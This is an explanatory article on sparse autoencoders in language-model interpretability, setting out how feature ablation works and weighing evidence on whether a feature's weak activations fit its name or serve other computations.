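# Does ablating a sparse autoencoder feature cost a model abilities because its weak activations serve other computations?

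## What is a sparse autoencoder feature, and what does ablating one remove?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to rewrite the internal activity of a larger network, usually a language model, as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry is called a feature. On each token (a word or piece of a word), a feature has an activation, a non-negative number that measures how strongly it fires. People or other language models usually give the feature a name, such as "Golden Gate Bridge", after looking at the text on which it fires most strongly. SAEs are a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what neural networks do by studying their internal parts.

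Ablating a feature means setting its activation to zero wherever it fires. This removes weak activations as well as strong ones, and features often fire weakly on text that has little to do with their names. If a feature's name covers everything it does, ablation should remove one concept and leave the model's other abilities intact. Otherwise, ablation may also harm unrelated abilities, depending in part on what it subtracts and from which tokens.

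### The residual stream and superposition

A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, processes text in a stack of layers. For each token, it passes a vector (a list of numbers) from layer to layer. This vector is called the residual stream, and it has 768 numbers in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that many studies still use. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) describes the stream as a shared communication channel. It starts as the token's initial encoding. Each attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) and each MLP block (a component that processes tokens one at a time) then reads from the stream and adds its result back. Because the results are added together, any later component can use the output of any earlier one.

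Researchers usually assume that a network represents a concept as a direction in the space of these vectors. Individual neurons are poor candidates for concepts because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such a neuron is called polysemantic, and a unit that responds to only one concept is called monosemantic.

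Superposition is one likely cause of polysemantic neurons. A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions at right angles to one another, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. A network can therefore represent more concepts than it has dimensions, provided that few of them are present at once. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced this effect in very small networks and showed that a network can also compute with concepts stored this way. But the directions overlap. If two of them have a cosine of 0.1 between them, a vector of length 10 along one has a component of length 1 along the other, even when the second concept is absent. It is less certain how far large models work like this. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) build on the theory and find it useful, but acknowledge that it has had little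 testing.

### The equations

An SAE is an attempt to recover the overlapping directions. Bricken and colleagues applied one to the 512 neurons of a one-layer transformer. Templeton and colleagues applied three to the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic, with dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features. The arithmetic is much the same in both. For each feature i, an encoder computes the activation from the activity vector x:

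f_i(x) = ReLU(w_i·x + b_i)

Here w_i is a vector of learned weights, b_i is a learned offset, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. A decoder then builds a reconstruction x̂ of the original vector:

x̂ = b + Σ_i f_i(x)d_i

The vector b is a fixed bias and d_i is the feature direction. With d_i scaled to length 1, f_i(x) is the length of the feature's contribution. Training adjusts all these quantities to minimise, on average over a very large sample of activity vectors, the loss

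L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i f_i(x)

The squared error penalises poor reconstruction. The other term penalises activation, which pushes most features to zero on any one token, and λ sets the trade-off between the two. In the SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet, fewer than 300 features were active per token on average.

*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) writes the encoder with an unspecified function σ in place of the ReLU above. The choice of σ determines which small activations are kept. ReLU keeps every positive value, however small. The TopK design from *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) keeps only the k largest values on each token. JumpReLU, from *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), sets values below a learned threshold to zero and leaves larger ones unchanged. The gated design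 from *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) uses one calculation to switch a feature on or off and another to estimate its strength.

The weights w_i, which determine when a feature fires, need not point the same way as d_i, the direction the feature contributes. Bricken and colleagues let the two differ and found that features with similar directions had encoder weights that pointed further apart, which reduces crosstalk between the features. In a replication that accompanies their paper, Neel Nanda measured a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between w_i and d_i.

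The loss has no term for meaning or for what the later layers do with the activity, so a feature may or may not match a human concept. For this reason, *A is for Absorption* (2024) calls the units of an SAE "latents" and uses "feature" only for the concept. Here, "feature" always means the unit.

### How features get their names

Training yields a numbered list of features. To name a feature, researchers run a large body of text through the model, record where the feature activates, and read the passages where it activates most strongly. Templeton and colleagues illustrate each feature with passages taken from the 20 that activate it most. The passages for feature 31164353 in their largest dictionary mention the Golden Gate Bridge, so they call it the Golden Gate Bridge feature.

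There are too many features for people to describe by hand, so language models write most of the descriptions. Bricken and colleagues gave Claude 2, an earlier Anthropic model, 49 passages for each feature: ten from the top of its activation range, two from each of twelve lower bands, five at random, and ten in which the feature's top tokens appear in other contexts. They then checked the description by having Claude use it to predict the feature's activations on sixty new passages. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, 40 passages of 32 tokens each, at a cost of about $200 per million features. Several of their scores measure how well a second model can use the description to tell passages where the feature fires from passages where it does not.

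A feature's description depends on which passages it is based on. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions based only on the passages that activate a feature most strongly tend to be concise and accurate for those passages, but miss much of what else activates it. Descriptions based on passages sampled evenly across the activation range can be too broad to be useful. Some features have no simple description in terms of the text that activates them, including one in their sample that made the model produce words related to reputation.

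A name based on a feature's strongest activations is best supported for those activations. The standard check is specificity, which measures how often the named concept is present when the feature fires. Templeton and colleagues found that specificity declines as activations weaken. "Weak" and "strong" are relative to each feature's own range, and the cutoff between them varies across studies.

### Ablation step by step

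An SAE's reconstruction is never perfect. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the original activity as

x = x̂ + ε(x)

where ε(x), the error term, is the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Adding the error term back keeps the SAE from disturbing the model: with no feature edited, the sum is exactly x and the output does not change. Ablating feature i on a token then takes five steps.

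1. Run the model up to the layer that the SAE describes, and take the vector x.
2. Encode x to obtain the activations of all the features.
3. Decode them to obtain x̂, and store the error ε(x) = x − x̂.
4. Set f_i to zero, leave the other activations as they are, and decode again. The new reconstruction is x̂ − f_i(x)d_i.
5. Add the stored error, and run the remaining layers on the result.

With x′ for the vector that goes on to the later layers,

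x′ = x̂ − f_i(x)d_i + ε(x) = x − f_i(x)d_i

The other features and the error term drop out of the formula, so the edit is one vector, d_i, multiplied by one number, however badly the SAE reconstructs the rest of the activity. Bricken and colleagues use this short form directly, subtracting f_i(x)d_i at every token of a passage.

Ablation thus changes the vector in proportion to the feature's activation. Suppose a feature fires at 8 on a token in a travel article and at 0.4 on a token in a recipe. Ablating it shifts the first vector by 8 units and the second by 0.4, in the same direction. Where the feature is inactive, the vector doesn't change. Each weak activation adds little, but there may be many of them. If the feature fired at 0.4 fifty times for each time it fired at 8, ablation would subtract a total of 20 units from the weak cases for every 8 from the strong ones. These totals measure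 only the size of the shifts, and how much a shift matters depends on what the later layers do with it.

Ablating a feature can worsen the model's predictions even at tokens where the feature is inactive, because attention heads in later layers carry information forward from tokens where it fired. Gao and colleagues therefore record changes to the output at the ablated token and those after it, over 16 tokens in all. Studies also differ in how many token positions they edit at once. In their case studies of single prompts, Templeton and colleagues ablate a feature at one position at a time. This requires a separate run of the model for each feature and position, so they often use an estimate called attribution instead, which multiplies the feature's activation by the slope of the output along d_i. In those case studies, the estimates had a correlation of 0.8 with the true ablation effects.

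Ablating a feature subtracts the amount that the encoder detected, which generally differs from the whole component of x along d_i. Other features with overlapping directions still contribute to that component, and the error term may too. A later layer that is sensitive to d_i may therefore still respond to what remains after the ablation.

### Other edits that resemble ablation

Several other operations have similar names, and they differ most on tokens where the feature is inactive. In the table, m_i is the feature's average activation over some body of text, and c is a value the researcher chooses.

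| Edit | New vector x′ | Change where the feature is silent |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | x − f_i(x)d_i | None |
| Ablation on the bare reconstruction | x̂ − f_i(x)d_i | Loses ε(x) |
| Mean ablation | x − (f_i(x) − m_i)d_i | Gains m_i d_i |
| Clamping to c | x − (f_i(x) − c)d_i | Gains c d_i |
| Deleting the direction | x − (d_i·x)d_i | Loses (d_i·x)d_i |

Running the model on the bare reconstruction leaves out the error term. *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (2024) describes interventions of this type, which replace the model's activity with the reconstruction and set one unit to a fixed value. Leaving out the error term does damage of its own, so the proper baseline is the same model running on the unedited reconstruction. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) measure a feature's importance against this baseline and report the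 damage from the reconstruction separately as the "splice cost".

Mean ablation replaces an activation with its average instead of zero, so that later layers receive a typical value. Marks and colleagues use it to test whether a small set of features is enough for the model to perform a task without the others, and they take the averages over the data for that task. On ordinary text, a sparse feature's mean is close to zero, so mean ablation and zero ablation are nearly the same. A feature that fires on one token in a thousand, with an average strength of 4 when it fires, has a mean of 0.004. On a dataset full of the feature's concept, the mean can be well above zero, and the two ablations then set the feature to clearly different values.

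Clamping forces the activation to a chosen value, which may lie far outside the natural range. Templeton and colleagues clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Negative values push the activity in the opposite direction. When a code-error feature was clamped to a large negative value, the model predicted the output that faulty code would have given if it were correct. Clamping to a negative value is much less selective than ablation. At c = −20, the travel token from the earlier example moves by 28 units and the recipe token by 20.4, where ablation moved them by 8 and 0.4. A silent token moves by 20 unless the experimenter restricts the edit to tokens on which the feature fires, and even then weakly active tokens move by just over 20. Harm from negative clamping is therefore poor evidence that the model was using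 the weak activations themselves.

Deleting the direction removes the whole component of x along d_i from every token, including any part that comes from overlapping features. If another feature fires at 5 and its direction has a cosine of 0.2 with d_i, deletion removes the one unit that feature contributes along d_i, while ablating feature i leaves that unit in place. Delisle and Tan use the same projection, written as I − vvᵀ, to remove the direction in which a model's activity varies most.

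### Measuring capability loss

Capability loss means worse performance on text or tasks that do not involve the ablated concept. The most direct measure is the loss per token, or cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss. An average loss of 3 corresponds to a perplexity of about 20, the same uncertainty as a random choice among 20 equally likely tokens. Delisle and Tan report that removing a single feature in GPT-2 can raise perplexity by 17%, or the average loss by about 0.16, although they trace such extreme cases to a few unusually large values in the model's activity.

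The average loss can hide large changes on individual tokens. If ablation raises the loss by 0.5 on one token in a thousand and changes nothing else, the average rises by only 0.0005. Improvements on some tokens can also offset damage on others. When Bricken and colleagues ablated a feature for Arabic script on a short Arabic passage, predictions of the Arabic tokens got worse and the prediction of a full stop got better. They recorded the change for each token, so we can compare the damage where a feature fires weakly with the damage where it fires strongly. Some studies also report the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much ablation changes the whole set of next-token probabilities. It can be above zero even when the probability of the correct token stays the same.

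A common score for SAEs, "loss recovered", assigns 100% to the intact model and zero to a model with all activity at the chosen site set to zero. Zeroing the residual stream is so destructive that even a poor reconstruction scores well by comparison. The largest SAE of Gao and colleagues, with 16 million features, scores 98.2% on this scale, but when GPT-4 runs on that SAE's reconstruction, it predicts text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute.

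Benchmarks test abilities closer to those users care about. MMLU, one of the most common, consists of four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from law to college chemistry. Its score is the share of correct answers, and guessing yields 25%. Accuracy changes only when the model's top-ranked option changes, so an ablation can make the correct answer considerably less probable without changing the score. Scores on small test sets are also noisy, since one changed answer out of 200 can move the score by half a percentage point.

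A drop in accuracy should also be compared with the drops from other ablations. Li and Subramani ablated sets of attention heads, MLP blocks and neurons instead of SAE features. For each task, they compared the drop from ablating the set selected for that task with the drops from ablating the sets selected for five other tasks and a random set of the same size and make-up. With one of their two selection methods, ablating the heads and MLP blocks selected for a task lowered accuracy on it by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than ablating those selected for other tasks. For an SAE feature, a comparable control would be to ablate another feature with a similar total activation on the same text, since ablating anything of that size may do some harm.

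## Where does the claim come from, and what must be true for it to hold?

The claim comes from an exchange on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers discuss new work. In June 2024, the month after Templeton and colleagues published their study of Claude 3 Sonnet, a researcher who posts as Robert_AIZI published *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* there. He objected, among other things, to naming features after their strongest activations, because a feature may respond to something else most of the time it fires. He thought this was true of the Golden Gate Bridge feature.

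He imagined two uses to show why this matters. Someone who found a feature for "aligned with human flourishing" could force it to ten times its maximum, and what it does at low levels would hardly matter. It would matter more for an alarm that shuts an AI down when its "code error" feature fires too much. If the feature also fires on many things that are not code errors, there will be many false alarms. A higher threshold would prevent some of them but would also miss some real errors.

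A commenter applied the second example to ablation. The commenter argued that if the feature fits the name "code error" only at its largest activations and does other things at lower ones, then ablating it will make the model less capable because "the lower activations were used in other computations". The problem is harder to avoid with ablation than with alarms, because an alarm can have a threshold, whereas ordinary ablation subtracts every activation, however small.

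The commenter was probably Logan Riggs Smith. In the reply, the commenter calls Robert_AIZI a "fellow co-author" and mentions an SAE trained only on chess data. Smith worked with Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) on *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, which uses models trained on chess and Othello games.

The reply reported no measurement of the predicted loss, and its argument was conditional. Nobody in the exchange had shown that the code-error feature fits its name only at its strongest activations. Templeton and colleagues plotted specificity against activation strength for four named features, but not for this one.

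The commenter also thought that Robert_AIZI had underemphasized the size of activations, and proposed dividing the feature's total activation on text about its concept by its total activation on all text. The result can differ greatly from a simple count of tokens. In the earlier example, a feature fires at 0.4 on fifty tokens for every token on which it fires at 8. If only the strong activation fits the feature's name, the name covers 2% of the tokens on which the feature fires but 29% of its total activation. Ablation shifts each token in proportion to the activation, so the weighted figure better measures how much of the edit falls on the named concept.

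Robert_AIZI answered that, for interpretation, it might help to treat a feature as off below about 50% of its maximum activation. This would hide the weak activations from a person inspecting the model, but it would change what ablation does only if the experimenter applied the same cutoff to the edit.

### The code-error experiments

The example in the exchange was a real feature, number 1013764 in the smallest of Anthropic's three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet. To test what makes it fire, Templeton and colleagues first wrote a short Python function for adding two numbers and misspelled a variable as "rihgt". The feature fired almost continuously from the misspelling on. It also fired on similar bugs in C and Scheme code, but not on misspelled words in English prose. It fired on code with no misspelling too, such as a division by zero or a function call with invalid input. They concluded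 that the feature represents a broad variety of code errors, though not necessarily all of them, and suspected that many other features represent different kinds of errors.

They then clamped the feature to test whether it affects what the model writes. When they clamped it to a large positive value on a prompt with bug-free code, the model made up an error message. When they clamped it to a large negative value on faulty code, the model gave the output of the corrected code, as described above. When they also added `>>>`, which Python displays when it is ready for input, the model rewrote the code correctly, but this result depended on the details of the prompt.

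These are good reasons to think that the feature has something to do with how the model handles bugs, but they don't test the claim about ablation. Clamping to a large negative value moves the vector much further than ablation would. There were also few prompts, all of them code. Testing the claim would require measuring the edited model on something unrelated, such as recipes or questions about law, which these experiments did not do.

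### The converse conjecture

The reply mentions the experiment with buggy code and describes it as an ablation. But the commenter cited it against a different conjecture, which is easy to confuse with the claim because it also involves weak activations. According to that conjecture, "code error" or "deception" may also be present in the weak activations of other features, and these features may cause the model to write faulty code or to deceive when several of them fire together.

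The original claim is that a feature contains more than its name suggests, so ablating it removes too much. If that is right, ablating the code-error feature should worsen the model's performance on text without code errors. The converse is that a concept extends beyond the feature named after it, so ablating the feature removes too little. In that case, the model should still recognise some bugs after the ablation. Both could be true of the same feature, and evidence against one is not evidence against the other.

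The commenter understandably thought that Anthropic's result counted against the converse. If several other features also carried the information that the code was faulty, editing one feature should have left enough information for the model to predict an error, but it did not predict one.

The size of the edit weakens this inference. Suppose the code-error feature fires at 5 on a bug, and other features with overlapping directions add 3 units along the same direction. Ablation would leave those 3 units, and a later layer might still detect the error from them. Clamping to −20 takes the total from 8 to −17, which also cancels the other features' contribution. So we can't tell from the experiment whether only the named feature carried the information or whether the negative push overwhelmed the rest. Setting the feature to zero on the same prompts would have been a fairer test.

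### Four premises

The commenter's sentence packs several statements into one. For the claim to be true of a given feature, four things must hold:

1. The feature fires weakly on text that does not contain the concept.
2. Later layers use those weak activations.
3. Ablation removes them.
4. Their removal causes a measurable share of the capability loss.

The first can be checked by observation, but this requires a cutoff for "weak" and a way to judge whether a text contains the concept, and both can be disputed. If a code-error feature fires on a recipe with a wrong quantity, one person may count this as off-concept firing and another may say the feature should have been called "mistake in a set of instructions".

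The second is the hardest to establish, because a later layer can respond to an activation without the model benefiting from it. A little calculus makes the difference clear. Let L be the total loss on a passage, and let g_t be the slope of L along the feature direction d_i at token t, which is the rate at which the loss rises as the vector at that token moves along d_i. For small shifts, the change in loss from ablating feature i is approximately

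ΔL ≈ −Σ_t f_i(x_t)g_t

Here x_t is the activity vector at token t. Removing the activation raises the loss where the slope is negative and lowers it where the slope is positive. Suppose the feature fires at 0.4 on fifty tokens of a recipe. If the slope is −0.01 at all of them, ablation raises the total loss by 0.2. If it is −0.01 at half of them and 0.01 at the other half, the changes cancel, even though later layers responded to the activation at every token. The weak activations help the model on the passage as a whole only in the first case, and look more like noise in the second.

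Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic did not expect very weak activations to be especially meaningful, and noted that rounding small ones to zero can improve specificity without adding much to the SAE's reconstruction error. They also noted that the largest activations affect the model's behaviour most. The commenter agreed that removing small activations affects the loss less than removing large ones, but concluded that small activations matter because removing them still has some effect. These positions are closer than they look, since activations that each matter little can still add up to a larger effect.

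An experiment on Pythia-70M, a small open language model, supports the commenter on this point. *Improving SAE's by Sqrt()-ing L1 & Removing Lowest Activating Features*, a LessWrong post, describes setting every activation below a single threshold to zero and running the model on the resulting reconstruction. Removing half of the active features on an average token raised the loss by about 0.08 per token, an 8% rise in perplexity. Both the reconstruction and the model's predictions became less accurate, whereas only the reconstruction should have if the small activations were noise that the SAE copied from the model.

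This is evidence that small activations matter collectively, but it does not establish the second premise, because the experiment removed small activations from all features at once and did not separate text that matched a feature's name from text that didn't. It also used the same threshold for every feature. Some features have activations ten times as large as others on average, so a threshold that removes only the weak activations of one feature may remove nearly all the activations of another, including those that best fit its name.

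The third premise follows from the definition of ablation and fails only if the experimenter deliberately spares some activations. But other features or the error term may also carry some of the information in a feature's weak activations, so removing those activations may not remove all of it. In that case, the fourth premise may be false even though the third is true.

The fourth premise, implied by the word "because" in the commenter's sentence, is that most of the damage comes from removing the feature's weak activations. This could be false even if the feature fires weakly on unrelated text and later layers make some use of it. Suppose that ablating a feature raises the total loss on a set of unrelated passages by 1.0, and that zeroing only its weak activations on the same passages raises it by 0.1. The first three premises could all be true, but the weak activations would account for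 little of the increase. Testing the fourth premise requires both measurements. Comparing them takes some care because the network is not linear, so the increases from removing the weak and strong activations separately need not add up to the increase from removing both.

### What follows from arithmetic alone

Ablating a feature can harm the model on a text only if the feature fires somewhere in that text. We can show this without an experiment if the error term is kept, because ablation then changes nothing at tokens where the feature is inactive. If the feature is inactive on every token, the later layers receive the same input as they would without ablation, and the output is the same apart from rounding errors.

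The same reasoning works backwards. If ablating a feature raises the loss on text without the concept, the feature must have fired on that text, and we can know this without inspecting its activations. In a model that processes text from left to right, like those discussed here, it must have fired at or before the token from which the model made the altered prediction, since later tokens can't influence earlier ones.

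This gives a minimum for how widely a feature fires. If ablation changes the model's answers to 30 of 1,000 exam questions, and the model picks its answers without randomness, the feature must have fired in at least those 30 cases. It may have fired anywhere in the prompt, including the instructions and worked examples, or in any reasoning the model wrote before answering. Ablating a feature that doesn't fire on the prompt can't change the first word of the response, but the feature may fire on a later word, and ablating it there can change what follows.

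Ablating a feature cannot change the loss on texts where the feature never activates, so any rise in the average loss must come entirely from texts where it does. If the feature activates in only 2% of a set of equally long documents and ablation raises the average loss by 0.001 per token, the loss in that 2% must have risen by an average of 0.05 per token.

All this shows that the feature fires on text unrelated to its concept, which is only part of the first premise. That firing may have been strong. A polysemantic feature might fire strongly on both code errors and Portuguese verbs, and ablating it would then hurt the model's Portuguese even if its weak activations did nothing. The loss also doesn't show that the activation had a function on that text, because any large enough shift in the vector may disrupt later layers, whether or not they were using what it removed.

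The argument also applies to ablation on the bare reconstruction, if the baseline is the unedited reconstruction. The two are identical wherever the feature is inactive, so their losses can differ only if the feature fired. The argument does not apply to negative clamping or mean ablation, which can do harm even on a text where the feature never fires.

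## Are a feature's weak activations about something other than its name?

Researchers consistently find that a feature's weak activations fit its name less well than its strong activations do. This partly supports the first premise, that the feature fires weakly on text without its concept. But much of the text that weakly activates the feature is still somewhat related to the concept, and it is less clear how much is unrelated.

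Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, describe two features in a small language model that sorts news articles by topic. One feature fires most strongly on mentions of nuclear weapons. At activations between 1.58 and 2.02, on a scale that runs to about 3, it fires on passages about troops in Afghanistan, a threat from Pakistan and a planned attack. The other feature fires most strongly on mentions of the Space Shuttle. Between 1.94 and 2.82, on a scale that runs to about 8, it fires on mentions of the Huygens space probe and Star Trek fans, and on the word "shuttled" in a story unrelated to space.

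These weak activations relate to the features' names in different ways. The Huygens probe is related to the Space Shuttle, since both are spacecraft. International conflict is a broader topic than nuclear weapons and includes nuclear threats. The story with the word "shuttled" is unrelated to the Space Shuttle apart from some shared letters.

The first premise is literally true in all of these cases, because the named concept is absent. But the claim about ablation concerns unrelated computations. If ablating the Space Shuttle feature made a model slightly worse at predicting text about space probes, the damage would still be close to the named concept. If ablating the nuclear weapons feature made it worse at predicting text about wars in general, we could have predicted the damage from a better name. Only weak activations on unrelated text fully support the premise, because no reasonable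 name would cover them.

Whether a passage fits a feature's name is a matter of judgement. Kerrigan and colleagues count a passage that mentions the USS Enterprise as unrelated to spacecraft, because they take the ship to be the aircraft carrier. The passage reads "like something from the uss enterprise", so it could just as well be about the starship in Star Trek. They describe drift away from a feature's name at lower activations as common, but two features with six passages at each level can illustrate the drift, not show that it is common. Their SAE also keeps only the eight largest activations on each token, so an activation that is weak for its own feature can still be one of the strongest on its token.

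### Arabic script and DNA

Specificity is easiest to measure when a computer can recognise the concept from the characters alone. Bricken and colleagues did this for the Arabic script feature in their one-layer model. They scored each token by how much more likely its text would be in Arabic script than in the training data as a whole:

log(P(s | Arabic script) / P(s))

Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fires. That share rises with activation, from 25% where the feature is barely active to 98% where its activation is above 5.

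About three quarters of the faintest activations fall on text that is not in Arabic script, yet Arabic is still about 190 times as common among the faintest activations as in the data as a whole. A faint activation is therefore evidence that the text is Arabic, but not enough on its own to make Arabic more likely than not.

The 25% figure doesn't show what the other text is, but a similar feature for Hebrew gives a hint. Its weak activations include text in other languages with non-Latin scripts. Such text is related to Hebrew, and "text in an unusual script" might be a fair description of what weakly activates the feature.

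Features that are otherwise nearly the same can also differ in how much they fire weakly outside the concept. Bricken and colleagues trained a second transformer on the same data from different random starting weights and found an Arabic feature there too. The two features' activations had a correlation of 0.91, but the second feature was more specific at activations between 0 and 1.

Their DNA feature shows how a test can make weak activations look less specific than they are. The test treated DNA as a random string of the letters A, T, C and G, and examined at least two tokens at a time, because a single token such as "CAT" also occurs in ordinary text. All ten randomly chosen passages with activations above 6 were DNA. At lower activations, the feature often fired where the test found no DNA. But when the researchers read a sample of passages from several activation levels, the feature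 was right in all but two of its disagreements with the test. The test had missed one sequence, "TGG AGT", because it contained a space.

The feature also fired on the punctuation in "5'-TCT", just before the DNA letters begin. That punctuation isn't DNA, but it indicates that DNA should come next, which is useful for predicting the next token. A count of off-concept firings will be too high if it includes tokens like this one.

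### Expected value plots

A histogram of activations counts every firing equally, so a feature that fires weakly very often will appear to be mostly about whatever triggers those weak activations. Bricken and colleagues also use an "expected value plot", from earlier work by Cammarata and colleagues, which weights each firing by its strength. If a feature fires at strength a on n(a) tokens, the histogram shows n(a) and the expected value plot shows a × n(a).

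The two plots correspond to two ways of averaging specificity over a feature's whole range. With s(a) for the share of firings at strength a that fit the name, they are:

by count: Σ n(a)s(a) / Σ n(a)

by strength: Σ a n(a)s(a) / Σ a n(a)

If a feature's stronger activations are more specific, its average specificity is higher when activations are weighted by strength than when they are counted equally. The Arabic feature's average is 81% when activations are counted equally, so its strength-weighted average should be higher. Bricken and colleagues report that most of the feature's total activation comes from Arabic script.

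The commenter on LessWrong proposed the average weighted by activation strength. A low value would mean that ablation mostly affects text unrelated to the feature's name. A high value would not rule out harm, because the remaining unrelated activations may still be large enough to matter if later layers depend on them.

### Four features in Claude 3 Sonnet

No simple test of the characters can tell whether a passage is about a tourist attraction. For Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues therefore asked another model, Claude 3 Opus, to rate how well a feature's description matched the text on which it fired. They used this scale:

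| Score | How the description relates to the text |
|---|---|
| 3 | It cleanly identifies the text that activated the feature |
| 2 | It is loosely related to that text, or related to the context near it |
| 1 | It is only vaguely related, or related to a more distant part of the context |
| 0 | It is irrelevant throughout the context |

Templeton and colleagues collected ratings for about 1,000 activations of each of four features, named for the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, popular tourist attractions and transit infrastructure, and plotted how often each rating occurred at each activation level. The strongest activations matched the descriptions very well, but the match became worse for all four features as activations weakened. They had chosen these features because they were straightforward to interpret, so other SAE features may match their descriptions less well.

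Templeton and colleagues found that a feature's weak activations were often connected to its strong ones. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, for example, fires weakly on other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and other monuments. The transit infrastructure feature fires weakly on mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use for which parts. These instructions have nothing to do with public transport, but the feature fires strongly on tunnels and even wormholes, so it may respond to the more general idea of a way through something.

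In *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, Robert_AIZI drew a much less favourable conclusion from the same plot for the Golden Gate Bridge feature. He pointed out that the median firing was in the range Claude had rated "irrelevant" to the bridge, and estimated by eye that fewer than 10% of firings were strong enough for the name to fit. He compared the name to calling water "the drowning liquid", which describes an extreme case and misses most of what water does.

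The two readings are compatible because Templeton and colleagues asked whether the name fits when the feature fires strongly, while Robert_AIZI asked whether it fits a typical firing. His question is more relevant to the first premise. A score of 0 means that the description is irrelevant to the whole context, so text that is merely related to the bridge should score above 0, at least if Claude applied the scale as written.

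Still, his estimate covers a single feature and comes from looking at a graph. Claude also rated each passage against the description it was given, so a 0 could mean either that the text is unrelated to the feature or that it fits only a broader description. Someone who knew only the name "transit infrastructure" might well give the instructions about through-holes a 0, while a broader description might lead them to give the same passage a 2. Finding out how many of the zeros are unrelated would require reading those passages together and looking for a wider idea that covers both them and the strong activations.

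### Why the sampling method changes the verdict

Robert_AIZI also objected to how Anthropic selected the examples it displayed. A made-up feature shows how much this can matter. Suppose it fires on 10,000 tokens, with activations from just above 0 to 10:

| Activation | Firings | Average strength | Share that fits the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 9,000 | 0.5 | 20% |
| 2–4 | 600 | 3 | 60% |
| 4–6 | 250 | 5 | 90% |
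| 6–8 | 100 | 7 | 100% |
| 8–10 | 50 | 9 | 100% |

The name fits all of the 20 strongest examples and 74% of a sample with equal numbers from each band. Deciles split the firings, sorted by strength, into ten groups of equal size. Nine of those groups lie entirely in the lowest band, and the name fits only 25% of a sample with equal numbers from each group. Weighting each firing by its strength gives 49%, assuming that firings that fit the name and those that don't are equally strong on average within each band.

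These figures are all correct, but they suit different purposes. The strongest examples are a reasonable guide to what clamping the feature to a high value will do. Deciles are better for predicting what a randomly chosen firing will be about, which someone designing an alarm would need to do. For ablation, the weighted figure describes where the edit falls, and in this example about half of the edit falls on text that doesn't fit the feature's name.

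Bricken and colleagues had already noted that a unit's strongest examples can mislead, because many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic until one examines their weaker activations. For their manual evaluation, they therefore divided each unit's activation range, from zero to its maximum, into 11 equal intervals. An annotator scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. The median score was 12 for feature intervals and 0 for neuron intervals, and the researchers considered features with scores above 8 quite interpretable. Examples from stronger intervals fit the annotator's interpretation better than those from weaker ones.

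This was a much harder test than reading only the strongest examples. But it gave an interval with very few firings as much weight as one with thousands, so activations in the median interval may be far stronger than the median firing. As a simple remedy, Robert_AIZI suggested printing beside each group of examples the percentage of firings it represents.

Zhang and Wang (2026) point out in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* that evenly spaced intervals are also sensitive to outliers. If one of the 10,000 firings in the example had an activation of 40, five equal bands would each be 8 units wide. Deciles would barely change, but the lowest of the five bands would contain more than 99% of the firings, including many previously classed as strong.

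### Comparing deciles without a description

If a feature's weak activations don't match its description, the problem may lie with either the activations or the description. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, avoid this ambiguity by leaving out the description. They show a person or a language model five short passages, four of which activate the feature, and ask which one doesn't. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The four activating passages come from the same decile of the feature's activations, so the test assesses weak and strong activations separately.

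They ran it mainly on SAEs for SmolLM2 135M, a small open model. On 105 features, people found the odd one out 64% of the time on average, and 78% of the time when the other passages came from the strongest deciles. Accuracy was up to 20% higher on the strongest decile than on the weakest, but it was well above chance even on the weakest. For the most interpretable features, accuracy was above 75% across all deciles.

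A feature's weak activations therefore tend to share something, but not necessarily what its strong activations share. For example, a feature might fire strongly on passages about nuclear weapons and weakly on passages about war in general, and both sets would be easy to tell from random text.

In a second version of the test, the feature fires on all five passages, but one comes from a different decile of activation strength. With four passages from the strongest decile and one from the weakest, a language model picked out the weak one 51% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. If a feature were simply on or off for a single concept, its weak and strong passages would look alike and the model would do no better than chance. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most features can't be both monosemantic and simply on or off.

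A weak passage among strong ones was harder to spot than a passage on which the feature doesn't fire at all. If weak activations were mostly unrelated to strong ones, the two should be about equally easy to spot. Many weak passages must therefore resemble the strong ones in some way, although the test can't show whether they are about a related subject or a vaguer one.

Given four weak passages and one strong one, the judge picked the strong one only about 13% of the time, below the 20% expected by chance. Perhaps the weak passages had so little in common that one of them usually looked more out of place. The result also makes it less likely that the features measure the degree of a single quality, such as anger, because then a strong passage among weak ones should be as easy to find as a weak one among strong ones.

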